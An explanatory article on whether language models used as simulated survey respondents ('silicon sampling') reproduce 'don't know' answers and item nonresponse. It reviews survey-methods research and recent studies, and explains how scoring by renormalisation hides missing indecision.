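# Can language models reproduce indecision and nonresponse when simulating the public?

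## What does it mean when a person answers "don't know", and how is a survey respondent simulated?

Silicon sampling means having a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) answer survey questions as if it were each of many people described to it, then treating the answers as a sample of the public. Political scientists introduced the method in 2022, and commercial research firms soon began to sell versions of it. It is attractive mostly because it is cheap and fast. A model can fill in a thousand questionnaires in minutes, including for populations that interviewers struggle to reach.

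In real surveys, some people say "don't know", some refuse a question, and some say they have not made up their minds. Survey researchers call this item nonresponse, meaning that a person takes the survey but gives no substantive answer to a particular question. A substantive answer takes one of the positions offered, including a neutral one. (Unit nonresponse is when a person selected for the survey does not take part at all.) A question's opinionation is the share of respondents who give a substantive answer. If 150 of 1,000 respondents say "don't know" or refuse, opinionation is 85%. A faithful simulated public would have roughly the same opinionation as the real one, on the same questions and among the same kinds of people.

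### What lies behind a "don't know"

Five people may answer "don't know" to the same survey question for different reasons, and the data file will hold the same code for each of them. Suppose the question is whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. One resident has never heard of the proposal and has no view. Another has thought about it a good deal and is ambivalent, because she wants cleaner air but worries about her brother's delivery business. A third is undecided in the ordinary sense, since he is following the debate and means to decide before the vote. A fourth is firmly against the charge but doesn't want to tell a stranger so, and a fifth wants the phone call to end.

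Lack of knowledge is therefore only one reason people answer "don't know". *Scale-Sensitive Response Behavior*, an article on answer scale design, repeats Jon Krosnick and Leandre Fabrigar's 1997 list of other reasons: ambivalence when the scale has no middle category, neutrality when it has no neutral category, failure to understand the question, uncertainty about what the scale points mean, and low effort. The first two are partly faults of the questionnaire. Adding a midpoint may turn some "don't know" answers into substantive ones even if respondents haven't learned or decided anything.

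Answers other than "don't know" can also hide the lack of an opinion. Some respondents choose "neither agree nor disagree", which is meant for people who have considered the matter and stand in between, because it is less embarrassing than admitting ignorance. Survey methodologists call this a "face-saving don't know". A status quo answer, such as "keep the roads free, as they are now", is a position, and a researcher should count it as one, though a person with no interest in the subject can also give it with little thought.

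### Opinions made up on the spot

Many people who do answer also seem to have no settled view, so the difficulty is not only in how "don't know" is coded. The political scientist Philip Converse argued this in 1964, using a survey that had asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten expected if everyone had flipped a coin.

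Converse used the three waves together to argue that this was more than people changing their minds. If opinions had drifted gradually, answers from 1958 should have predicted the 1960 answers better than those from 1956 did, but the two predicted them about equally well. Converse explained the pattern by splitting the public into a group with perfectly fixed views and a group answering at random. The fixed group's answers correlate perfectly between any two waves and the random group's don't correlate at all, so in the simplest case the overall correlation is about equal to the share of the public with fixed views, however far apart the waves are. This model fitted almost exactly on a question about the roles of government and private enterprise in areas such as housing and electric power, where it put fewer than 20% of the electorate in the group with real opinions. It fitted other questions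 less well. Researchers have since called the absence of a settled view a "non-attitude", and an answer made up on the spot may hide it.

Critics, Christopher Achen prominent among them, replied that the questions were at fault. On their account people hold stable "true attitudes", and the wobble arises when they try to fit those attitudes to vague survey language. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected both positions. They observed that "measurement error" made up half or more of the variance of typical attitude questions, and that nobody could say what it consisted of. Their own theory rests on three axioms:

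- Most people hold opposing considerations on most issues, a consideration being any reason for favouring one side over the other.
- People answer by averaging over the considerations that are salient at that moment.
- Which considerations come to mind is partly a matter of chance, with a tilt towards whatever the person has thought about recently.

In this view, a respondent samples a few considerations from memory and reports their average. Someone who rarely thinks about the issue may recall only one consideration and answer from that.

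The evidence came largely from a 1987 pilot survey with 457 respondents, 360 of whom took part in a second interview a month later. Interviewers asked standard policy questions about jobs, government services and aid to Black Americans, and had people say what was on their minds. Half the sample got these probes after answering, and between 36% and 48% of them showed some sign of conflict, depending on the issue. In the other half, interviewers made people stop and think before answering, and the figure rose to about 75%. One teacher gave opposite answers in the two interviews, though neither was random or insincere. In May the teacher emphatically wanted more government spending because schools were in crisis. In June the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

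Context can have the same effect on a whole sample. Zaller and Feldman recount a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans said they would admit communist reporters to the United States. That share rose to 73% when interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia.

In their figures from a 1980 panel survey, 17% of respondents were unsure in January whether the government should cut services. About a third of them were unsure again in June. The rest had taken a position, and a similar number of other respondents had become unsure. On relations with Russia, fewer than half of those unsure in January were unsure again in June. So "don't know" answers are about as unstable as the opinions people give. A simulation might reasonably aim to match the share of unsure people in a group. Matching which individuals are unsure on a given day is much harder, because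 even people's own earlier answers don't reliably predict it.

People also say "don't know" to save effort. Krosnick (1991), in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures*, borrowed the word "satisficing" to describe how people settle for a passable answer when a good one would take real mental work. Krosnick's examples include agreeing with whatever the question asserts, rating a series of items much the same, endorsing the status quo, saying "don't know", and picking an option at random. Low effort therefore produces substantive answers as well as missing ones, and a survey that discourages "don't know" may push tired respondents towards one of the other shortcuts.

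### The question helps to set the rate

People will often give an opinion when asked for one, even about a law that does not exist. In the best-known demonstration, published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked local residents whether the fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. About a third gave an opinion. When the interviewer first asked whether they had one, a tenth or less did. Bishop's group attributed the difference largely to pressure from the wording of ordinary questions, which implies that a competent adult has an answer, and from interviewers, who tend to treat "don't know" as a failure to co-operate.

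It is less clear how those people chose their answers. They may have answered at random. Or they may have guessed what a "Public Affairs Act" would probably contain and responded to that, which is sensible when the interviewer seems to know the subject. If they guessed, their answers carry some information, perhaps about trust in government, but none about the Act.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran similar comparisons on real issues and gathered them in a 1981 book, *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*. Their split-ballot experiments gave a random half of the sample a "standard" version of a question and the other half a "filtered" version. The standard version did not mention "don't know", and interviewers recorded it only if a respondent volunteered it. The filtered version offered it openly, which typically moved a fifth to a quarter of the whole sample from substantive answers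 to "don't know". Schuman and Presser called these people floaters, because they would give an opinion on the standard form but not on the filtered one. Among those who still took a side, the balance between the sides usually changed little.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether surveys should offer a "don't know" option. Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments in three household surveys. The least educated respondents were the most likely to choose the option. It was also chosen more often late in the interview, by people who answered in secret, and by people who put little effort into the survey. Omitting the option did not make the remaining answers worse, as measured by their consistency over time and how they responded to a change in the question. These results look more like satisficing than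 a real lack of opinion, and for two decades many survey designers took them as a reason to omit the option. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024) reopens the question, noting that the interviews took place face to face or by telephone around 1990. Most people now answer surveys alone at a screen, without an interviewer waiting for a reply.

The public's rate of "don't know" on an issue depends on the question's wording, the options offered and the mode of interview, so a simulation has no single true rate to match. If a model answers "don't know" 5% of the time, that might be close to the human rate for a question that doesn't mention the option, but far too low for the filtered version of the same question. A fair test has to give the model the form that the human respondents saw and compare its answers with the figures from that form.

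### Whose opinions go missing

If floaters were split on an issue in the same way as everyone else, their "don't know" answers would only make a poll less precise. The stable balances of opinion that Schuman and Presser found suggest that this is often nearly true. The political scientist Adam Berinsky argued, in articles from 1999 onwards and in his 2004 book *Silent Voices*, that on some important subjects floaters are split differently, and that their silence biases the results in one direction.

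In Berinsky's two main cases, nonresponse distorts measured opinion for different reasons. He called this distortion exclusion bias. On racial policy, such as school integration, some opponents say "don't know" rather than give an answer that might make them look prejudiced, so measured opinion comes out more liberal than actual opinion. On social welfare, the people who most often give no answer are poorer and less educated, and they have had less help from schooling and political debate in putting their interests into the language of a survey question. They would also tend to favour a larger welfare state if they did answer, so measured opinion comes out too conservative.

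An invented example shows how large such a bias can be. Suppose that half the public is well off and half is poor, and that 40% of the well-off and 70% of the poor lean towards a welfare programme. Suppose also that 10% of the well-off and 40% of the poor say "don't know". True support is 55%, but support among those who answer is 52%, because the poor make up half of the public but only two fifths of those who answer. A three-point bias is small on one question, but it recurs in the same direction on every question where the same people don't answer.

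The correction depends on a judgement about what people who gave no opinion would have said, which nobody can observe directly. Berinsky estimated it from the answers of similar people who did give one. Converse thought that many people who give no opinion have none to report, which would leave no hidden opinion to recover from them. Both views can be right about different people answering the same question.

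### From a described person to a simulated sample

*Out of One, Many* (Lisa Argyle and colleagues, 2023) is the founding study of silicon sampling and first circulated in 2022. It used GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, and the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of American voters. Most later work uses variations of its procedure.

A researcher begins with a persona, a description of the person the model is told to answer as. Argyle's team based each persona on a real ANES respondent, using attributes such as race, gender, age, party, ideology, church attendance and interest in politics. In one study, they wrote these as a short first-person backstory that broke off where the person was about to name a presidential candidate. In another, they wrote an interview transcript with the respondent's actual answers filled in and the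 last one left blank. GPT-3 continued the text, and its continuation became the simulated person's answer. The team did this for everyone in the sample, then tabulated the answers and compared them with the human ones. For vote choice, the correlation with the real answers was above 0.90.

This first test could reveal little about indecision. For votes, *Out of One, Many* looked only at the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the two main candidates and assigned the persona to whichever one passed 0.50, so a simulated person could not be undecided. The interview study kept only the 1,782 of 4,270 human respondents who had answered every relevant item. ANES invites people to say that they haven't thought much about a question, but the prompt for GPT-3 left that invitation out. These choices were reasonable for the purpose, which was to see whether relationships between attitudes and demographics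 carried over from people to the model.

Pollsters usually lack a full set of attributes for each individual before running a survey, so in a later paper, *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) built personas from group totals. They took the distribution of each of eight characteristics in the ANES 2020 sample, drew a value from each at random, wrote the result up in the first person, and put the vote question to GPT-3.5. Ten such samples of 5,441 simulated people gave Joe Biden between 56.6% and 58.0% of the vote, against about 59% among the real respondents. Drawing each characteristic separately ignores the links between party, ideology and religion, so the sample will include many combinations that are rare in life. The output format again left no room for indecision, because the researchers cut the reply off after two tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) and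 coded it as a vote for one candidate or the other.

Every stage of the procedure involves choices, and their effects accumulate. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four of them: the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail in the persona, and how the response scales are presented. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of the next token. The paper also tests whether such choices could change the conclusions of Argyle's interview study. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares fast and slow sampling modes with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and finds the fast mode as good as the slow one or better, at much lower cost. Even with this newer model, samples from both modes differed meaningfully from the human reference samples.

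### Three ways to read an answer

Once the model has the persona and the question, the researcher has to obtain an answer from it. Suppose the options for the city-centre charge are A for support, B for oppose and C for "don't know".

The simplest method is to have the model pick one option and record its choice, as an interviewer would. At temperature zero, the model gives its most likely answer nearly every time, so almost all of a thousand copies of the same persona will give the same answer. At higher temperatures, their answers vary more.

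A researcher with access to the model's internals can skip the picking and read the token probabilities. Before producing its next token, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could produce. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, describe the standard version. The prompt lists the options with letters and ends at the word "Answer". If the model gives the letter of option *i* a probability πᵢ, the researcher reports

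pᵢ = πᵢ / (π₁ + … + πₖ)

for *k* options, so that the shares add up to one. Suppose that the model puts 0.55 on A, 0.35 on B, 0.04 on C and 0.06 on tokens that are not options. The reported shares are then about 59%, 37% and 4%. If the researcher does not list C, or leaves it out of the sum, the same model reports 61% support and 39% opposition, and nothing in the result hints that a third possibility existed.

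Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and found that all of them favoured whichever option was labelled A. After averaging over different orders of the options to remove that effect, the models' answers were mostly spread close to evenly, whatever the question. These models are old, so it shouldn't be assumed that current ones show the same even spread. Shuffling the options is still a sensible precaution, especially when "don't know" would otherwise always come last.

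In a verbalised distribution, the model states a probability for every answer option instead of playing one person. For example, it might give 50% support, 35% oppose and 15% "don't know" among people who fit a given description. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) cites earlier evidence that models describe the distribution of opinion in a group better than they simulate it. The method also works when companies do not release token probabilities. Bang's team could read these probabilities directly for the open models in their study, but not for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, so they used single answers from that model.

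The three methods can disagree partly because a probability attached to a persona can mean two things. "60% support" may mean that six in ten people who fit the description support the charge, or that this one person would say "support" on six days out of ten. Survey theory distinguishes the two. Converse's coin-flippers and Zaller and Feldman's vacillating teacher may each give different answers at different times, while two neighbours with identical demographics may have settled views and disagree with each other. Similarly, a 15% share of "don't know" could mean that a minority are always unsure or that the whole group is sometimes unsure.

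Most evaluations assume the first meaning. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) describes them as treating the model as a respondent drawn at random from the people who match the persona. To test this assumption, Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 personas from real participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and compared human and model answers to 15 attitude questions. The personas' attributes explained 19% of the variation in the human answers. The same measure was 62% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The variation between repeated runs of the same persona was only 12% of the human variation that the attributes left unexplained. These models repeatedly answered much as a typical person with the profile would.

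Random variation in a model's answers can't replace the missing differences between people. Bang and colleagues studied stability over time using a survey that questioned most of its participants again ten days later. With the open model Qwen3.8-27B, two answers sampled from the same persona agreed less often than a real person's two answers. Raising the temperature or adding a backstory made the simulated public look more varied, but mainly by making each persona less consistent, at between 33% and 59% of human reliability. A pollster could similarly add noise until the simulation produced a realistic number of "don't know" answers, but they would still come from the wrong people.

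## Do simulated respondents say "don't know" as often as people do?

In the most direct comparison published so far, 29% of real people answered "don't know" to a question about housing policy, and none of their simulated counterparts did. But few other studies report both rates, and one of them suggests that a newer model gave an uncommitted answer too often on some questions.

### A real poll and its simulated copy

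*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) used a poll of 1,500 American adults that the survey firm Verasight ran on its online panel in June 2025. G. Elliott Morris, a polling analyst, and the firm's data team wrote a persona for each respondent, giving age, gender, race, education, income, state, ideology and party. They sent a model the persona, the question and the answer options, including "Don't know/not sure", and told it to return the most likely option. People and model therefore received the same form of the question, which a fair test requires. Morris tried several OpenAI models. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, came closest to the human results, and the newer o3 and GPT-5 did worse.

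There were three questions, and Morris gives "don't know" rates for two of them.

| Question and answer | Real respondents | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump's job performance: approve | 42% | 39% |
| Disapprove | 55% | 60% |
| Don't know | 3% | about 0% |
| Local zoning rules: limit them to build more homes | 28% | 59% |
| Keep them unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

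The other models hardly ever answered "don't know" about Trump either. In a sample of 1,500, they would give roughly 45 too few "don't know" answers on Trump and roughly 435 too few on zoning.

The missing "don't know" answers account for only part of the zoning error. Even if everyone who said "don't know" had leaned towards limiting the rules, support would have been 57%, still below the simulated 59%. So the model must also have been wrong about people who did have an opinion. Its majority answer was the one the fewest real people chose.

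The zoning question is a much better test of whether a model reproduces "don't know" answers than the Trump question. Nearly every American adult has some view of Trump, so a simulation that never answers "don't know" loses very little accuracy. The persona also includes party and ideology, which largely determine the answer, and the model's training data contains years of polls on the same question. Few people follow zoning closely, and the parties are not neatly divided on it. The questionnaire had to explain the proposal, with a sentence on its benefits and drawbacks, before asking for a view.

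The question also presented the proposal as part of an "Abundance Agenda", a label that became prominent after the model's training data ended. Morris says the data ended in September 2024, while Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, say October 2023. In either case, the data could not have included the results of a poll taken in June 2025. It probably included a great deal about zoning, because people have argued about that for decades, but it lacked evidence of how the public would answer this question.

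A single question can't show which of these differences matters. The zoning question was obscure, weakly partisan and new, and an obscure question that wasn't new might have given a different result. The share of people who said "don't know" would also change with the wording. Some may have said it because they had never heard of an Abundance Agenda, and might have answered a plainer question about apartment buildings.

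The instruction to return the most likely answer is a bigger problem for interpreting the zero. Suppose a model's estimates matched the public exactly, and it gave every persona a 43% chance of "keep unchanged", a 29% chance of "don't know" and a 28% chance of "limit". Under the instruction, it would answer "keep unchanged" all 1,500 times, so its simulated public would contain no indecision even though its estimate of indecision was exactly right. The result therefore shows that a common way of running a silicon sample can erase "don't know", but not that the model was unable to estimate how many people were unsure. The instruction doesn't explain the 59%, however, since a model with accurate estimates would have picked the other side.

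Verasight sells surveys of real people and gains if clients distrust cheaper simulated ones, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the result. Morris prints the prompt and the questions, so repeating it would be easy. The firm's own follow-ups, *Synthetic Sampling Report II* and *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), mostly tested whether richer personas and newer models would reduce the errors.

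### Other countries and later models

Few of the many silicon samples run by academic researchers can confirm or contradict Morris, because researchers often remove "don't know" before comparing simulated answers with real ones. González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, simulated 1,482 respondents to a national survey in Chile on 16 questions. The answer options they list include "neither approves nor disapproves" for the president but no "don't know" for any question, and they report no "don't know" rates. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) drops "don't know" and refusals from each item and leaves for future work a simulation with an explicit option to abstain.

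*Can large language models estimate public opinion about global warming?* (Lee, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a study of American views, offers a possible counter-example. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two kinds of persona, one with demographics only and one that added the person's other views related to global warming. According to a summary published under the same title by George Mason University's Center for Climate Change Communication, few human or simulated respondents answered "don't know" when asked whether global warming is happening, but the answer was slightly more common in the human survey and in GPT-4 with the fuller persona than in the other simulations.

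GPT-4 sometimes answered "don't know", and it came closer to the human rate when it had more information about the person. Perhaps a person's other answers reveal something about how engaged or sure they are that age and party do not. But this is weak evidence against Morris, because Americans have been answering that question for years, and when few people are unsure, a model can come close to the right rate without being good at simulating indecision.

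*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* studied fast and slow sampling with GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026. It used personas built from 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey, with 30 simulated answers for each. Eight questions asked about the effects of immigration, and the options were "disagree", "hard to say" and "agree", scored 0, 1 and 2. "Hard to say" falls between a neutral midpoint and "don't know", and was the closest option respondents had to an undecided answer.

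The study reports means and standard deviations and no share for each option, but the share can be worked out. An answer of 0 or 2 is exactly one step from the middle, and a middle answer is zero steps from it. The average squared distance from 1 is therefore the share of people who did not say "hard to say", which gives

share saying "hard to say" = 1 − (mean − 1)² − SD²

About 15% of people found it hard to say whether immigration gives people from poor countries a better living, based on the human mean of 1.48 and standard deviation of 0.79. Every simulated answer was "agree" in both the fast and the slow samples, so the simulated mean was 2.00 with no spread.

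On whether immigration leads to social conflict, the same calculation implies that about 23% of the human sample answered "hard to say". The simulated means were both 0.91, with standard deviations of 0.23 and 0.24, which implies that roughly nine in ten simulated answers were "hard to say". The exact share is uncertain because the published figures are slightly inconsistent (a mean of 0.91 allows at most 91%, but the formula gives about 94%). Still, "hard to say" seems to have been by far the most common simulated answer.

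If that reading is correct, models do sometimes choose the uncommitted option. GPT-5.4 never chose it on one question but chose it several times as often as people did on another. Averaging the two results would make this simulated public look more undecided than the real one.

### How a rare answer can be over-predicted and still disappear

Verasight's next broad test seems at first to show the opposite of its zoning result. For *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026), the firm invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, then asked them of 2,000 American adults in December 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then answered the same questions as each respondent, using personas that now included the person's 2024 vote.

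The main analysis covers 52 single-answer questions with a total of 305 response options. The simulated share of an option differed from the real share by 14.5 percentage points on average. The average error was smallest for political questions, at 12.1 points, and largest for health care questions, at 23.4. Morris and Leff fitted a line predicting the simulated shares from the real ones, and its slope was 0.82, where a perfect simulation would give 1. The simulation tended to overestimate options that few people chose and underestimate popular ones. Morris and Leff suggest that the model defaults to more even distributions when it is uncertain.

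"Don't know" is usually a rare answer. If GPT-5.2 inflates rare options, a 3% rate of "don't know" among real people should rise in the simulation, but with GPT-4o-mini it fell to almost nothing. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies used different models and Morris and Leff give no separate figure for "don't know". Even a single model can inflate rare options in general while producing too few "don't know" answers.

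Detailed tables that Verasight published for three of the questions show how. Five of the options in them attracted between 5% and 15% of real people. Three of the five got no simulated answers at all. The other two got far too many:

- 11% of people said they unplug from all devices a few times a month for their wellbeing, against 53% of simulated people.
- 15% said it was "sometimes" easy to get the health care they needed, against 60% of simulated people.

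The five rare options averaged about 10% of real answers and about 23% of simulated answers, even though most of them disappeared from the simulation.

This happens partly because a model can under-predict a 5% option by at most five points but over-predict it by up to 95. When errors are averaged, a few large overestimates can outweigh many cases where the model never chooses the option.

The slope of 0.82 could also arise if the simulated answers were concentrated on the wrong options rather than spread too evenly. The slope of a fitted line equals the correlation between the real and simulated shares multiplied by the ratio of their spreads, and it falls below 1 in either case. The tables look more like the first case. When asked how important an undergraduate degree is in today's job market, 43% of people said "somewhat important", as did 100% of the simulated respondents.

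If a model always gives the answer it rates most likely for each persona, an option is chosen by every persona for whom it ranks first and by no others, whatever probability the model assigns it. Several studies find this kind of narrowing. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) put the same persona and question to a model 50 times, using 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For 57% of the persona-question pairs, all 50 answers were identical. Across the European questions that Suchecki and Florès studied, the most frequent answer made up an average of about 30% of human responses and about 46% of responses from each of their two models. In Chile, González-Bustamante and colleagues report identical scores for three different models on trust in political parties. These are exactly the scores that would result if every persona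 gave the answer that 94% of real people gave.

Of the 77 options on the January study's questions that allowed several answers, Morris and Leff found 24 that no simulated respondent selected, including one that 40% of real people had chosen. They excluded these questions from the main analysis because the results were so poor.

Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, calls this "support collapse". Doudkin, who works at the AI company Minds AI Labs, tested panels of up to 500 personas on three sets of questions, using three to five models for each set. When each answer option is counted once per model, 66 of the 128 were never chosen. Two of five models produced no personas who had visited an emergency room, although 22% of the real Americans in the survey had. "No visit" is the better guess for almost any single persona,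 but repeating that guess for 500 personas misrepresents the population.

Doudkin's work suggests that the instruction in Morris's prompt does not fully explain the zeros. Doudkin's standard prompt told the model to answer according to what was typical and plausible for such a person. Removing that phrase on one set of questions did not change the number of empty options, and neither did asking for one randomly drawn person in another variant. An instruction to pick the most likely answer probably makes the collapse more certain, but models do much the same without it.

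When the same models stated a probability for each option, none of the 128 came out empty, but any probability above zero was enough to count. Gong and colleagues provide a stronger comparison using GPT-4o-mini, the model behind the zoning result. They had it answer each of 84 policy questions from a large American election survey 20 times as a member of each demographic group, and separately had it describe the group's distribution of answers. The individual answers had a standard deviation 0.42 below the human one on average, while the described distributions were slightly too wide, by 0.04. So the model's descriptions reflected how much people differ reasonably well, but much of that variation was lost when it gave individual answers. Gong's team did not report "don't know" rates, so we can only guess whether the same is true of indecision.

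This process tends to eliminate "don't know" because it is seldom the most common answer. Even on zoning, where nearly three in ten people chose it, more people wanted to keep the rules. It can survive only where the model rates it above every substantive answer for some kind of persona. If the reading of the Singapore figures is right, that happened with "hard to say" on social conflict, and almost the whole sample then gave that answer. When few people chose "don't know" in the first place, losing it adds little to a simulation's average error, so a low average error is weak evidence that the simulation reproduces these answers.

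### Getting the rate right with the wrong people

A simulation should match how often people answer "don't know," which questions they give that answer to, and which kinds of people give it. The overall rate is the easiest of these to match.

A simulation can match the overall rate of "don't know" answers without matching who gives them. Suppose that 290 of 1,000 real people say "don't know", and that a simulation produces exactly 290 such answers but assigns them at random. Only about 84 of the real "don't know" people will have a simulated counterpart who says the same. Graduates and early school-leavers will appear about equally unsure, even if they differ in reality. Researchers therefore can't use the simulation to learn who lacks an opinion, which they need to know to judge whose views a poll is missing.

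Individual people's "don't know" answers are too unstable for a simulation to match one by one, so this second test has to look at questions and groups. The evidence on questions comes from only two pairs, far too few to establish a general pattern, but the models did badly on both. In Morris's poll, the human "don't know" rate rose from 3% on Trump's approval to 29% on zoning, while the simulated rate did not change. In Singapore, the share of people saying "hard to say" differed by eight points between the two questions discussed above, while the simulated share apparently went from nobody to nearly everybody.

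A Pew Research Center experiment in the United States and Australia provides a human benchmark. It added a "don't know" option to questions about world leaders, and in both countries the groups most likely to choose it included women, people without a college degree and the youngest respondents. None of the simulation studies discussed here reports whether its "don't know" answers come from the same groups, and Morris's zoning test produced no such answers.

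The gap reflects how researchers usually evaluate silicon samples. Ku, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, observe that most evaluations compare distributions without checking predictions for individual respondents. The distribution of answers to one question can look right even if the simulated respondents are implausible as individuals.

*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) measures how well a simulated sample covers the combinations of answers that real respondents give. No model matched a human sample. Under the main settings, every model did worse than a crude baseline that draws each answer separately and ignores how a person's answers are related. This matters for indecision because some real respondents say "don't know" repeatedly in a questionnaire. A simulation could have the right rate of "don't know" answers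 on every question and still include no respondents who give that answer repeatedly.

Demographic details may not help much with placement either. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. On American social attitudes, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model only tied with it. On values questions covering 63 countries, models that gave a single answer were 14 to 22 points less accurate than the table. Group membership also predicted the models' answers far more strongly than it predicts real people's. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulated answers.

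If models treated "don't know" in the same way, they would assign it mostly to a few types of people. On the health care question in Verasight's tables, 17% of real people with incomes under $50,000 and 10% of those with incomes above $150,000 said that care was "sometimes" easy to get. In the simulation, the figures were 100% and 4%. If "don't know" answers followed that pattern, the simulation would show every poor person lacking an opinion, even if poor people actually lacked one only slightly more often than rich people.

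## How do scoring methods hide missing indecision?

Morris kept "don't know" answers in his comparison, so he could see that no simulated respondent gave one about zoning. Many researchers instead delete "don't know" answers and refusals from the human data and rescale the remaining answers to add up to 100%, a step known as renormalisation. They then compare the result with a simulation that often had no "don't know" option. Both publics now have an opinionation of 100%, so the comparison can't show that the simulated public had too many opinions.

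### What renormalisation does to a score

Total variation distance is a simple measure of how far apart two sets of survey results are. For each answer option, take the gap between the real and the simulated share, ignoring its sign. Then add up the gaps and halve the total:

distance = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₖ − qₖ|)

Here pᵢ is the share of real people choosing option *i*, qᵢ is the simulated share, and *k* is the number of options. The distance is the share of simulated respondents who would have to change their answer for the simulated results to match the real ones. For example, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports a distance of 22 points from human results when a model described the whole distribution in one call, less than half the distance when answers were simulated separately.

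In Morris's zoning poll, 28% of real people wanted to limit the rules, 43% wanted to keep them and 29% didn't know. The simulated figures were 59%, 41% and 0%. The gaps are 31, 2 and 29 points, and the distance is half their sum, or 31 points.

Removing "don't know" leaves two human answers that make up 71% of the sample, so they become 28/71 = 39.4% and 43/71 = 60.6%. The simulated figures don't change, but both gaps are now 19.6 points, and so is the distance. The measured error has fallen by more than a third.

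Renormalisation can hide the whole error. Suppose 35.5% of the public support a proposal, 35.5% oppose it and 29% don't know, while a simulation gives 50%, 50% and 0%. With "don't know" included, the distance between the two is 29 points. After "don't know" is dropped and the remaining shares are renormalised, the real public is also split 50/50, so the distance is zero even though the simulation assigned opinions to the 29% who didn't know.

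Renormalisation can also make the wrong simulation look better. Suppose a second simulation had given 43% for limiting the rules, 28% for keeping them and 29% for "don't know". It would have the two sides the wrong way round but the right number of undecided people. With "don't know" included, its distance is 15 points, about half that of Morris's simulation. After renormalisation, its distance rises to 21.1 points, which is larger than that of Morris's simulation, even though Morris's has no undecided people.

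Renormalising also changes the simulation's target from the whole public to the people who answered. In the earlier welfare example, support was 55% in the whole public and 52% among those who answered. A simulation that returned 55% would be right about the whole public but would have a three-point error against a renormalised benchmark.

### Where the "don't know" answers go

*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* put ten ANES questions to three models to test whether changing the prompt would make them less inclined to give socially approved answers. For each question, the study dropped the human answers coded as "don't know", refused or inapplicable and renormalised the rest, so that the human and simulated answers would cover the same options. A person who skipped one question still counted on the others. The models could choose only from the substantive answers,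 so their opinionation was 100% by design.

One of the study's rewordings also makes it harder to tell a neutral answer from no answer. In a question about admitting refugees, the study changed the option "neither favor nor oppose" to "no clear position", then compared the results with answers from people who had seen the original wording. The original option is a neutral position, while the new one sounds more like indecision.

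Removing "don't know" answers is most surprising in research about uncertainty. Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025), in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested whether small open models are less certain about questions that divide people more. Their main dataset was 2,998 American survey questions from the Roper Center, a polling archive. They measured human uncertainty by the entropy of the answer percentages, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when every answer is equally common.

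Before calculating it, they removed options such as "don't know/refused", "not sure/skipped" and "no answer", then renormalised. They also discarded 332 questions left with fewer than two options. They kept "none of the above" because someone who picks it is actively rejecting the other answers. They explained that they wanted to study how a model behaves when it makes a decision, and that its tendency to refuse was a separate subject.

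That aim is coherent, and several measures of model uncertainty did track human disagreement, with correlations above 0.5 for every model. But the human measure covers only disagreement among people who gave an opinion. Suppose 27% of the public supports a policy, 3% opposes it and 70% doesn't know. Dropping the "don't know" answers and renormalising gives a 90 to 10 split. Its entropy is 0.47, on a scale that runs to 1 for two options, so this public would count as fairly certain even though most of it has no view.

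Other researchers exclude some respondents entirely. In *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) had models predict some of a person's answers from that person's other answers. One of their two surveys, about light electric vehicles, had 646 respondents. Before testing the models, they excluded the third who had missing or "don't know" answers, leaving 426. None of the answers the models had to predict could therefore be "don't know", so a model could lose points for predicting the wrong opinion but not for predicting an opinion when the person had given none.

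Two widely used opinion benchmarks treat these answers with more care. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. It used the Wasserstein distance instead of total variation distance, because total variation ignores the order of the answers. Under total variation, if everybody said "a great deal", a model that said "a fair amount" would be as wrong as one that said "not at all". The Wasserstein distance also counts how far along the scale an answer has to move.

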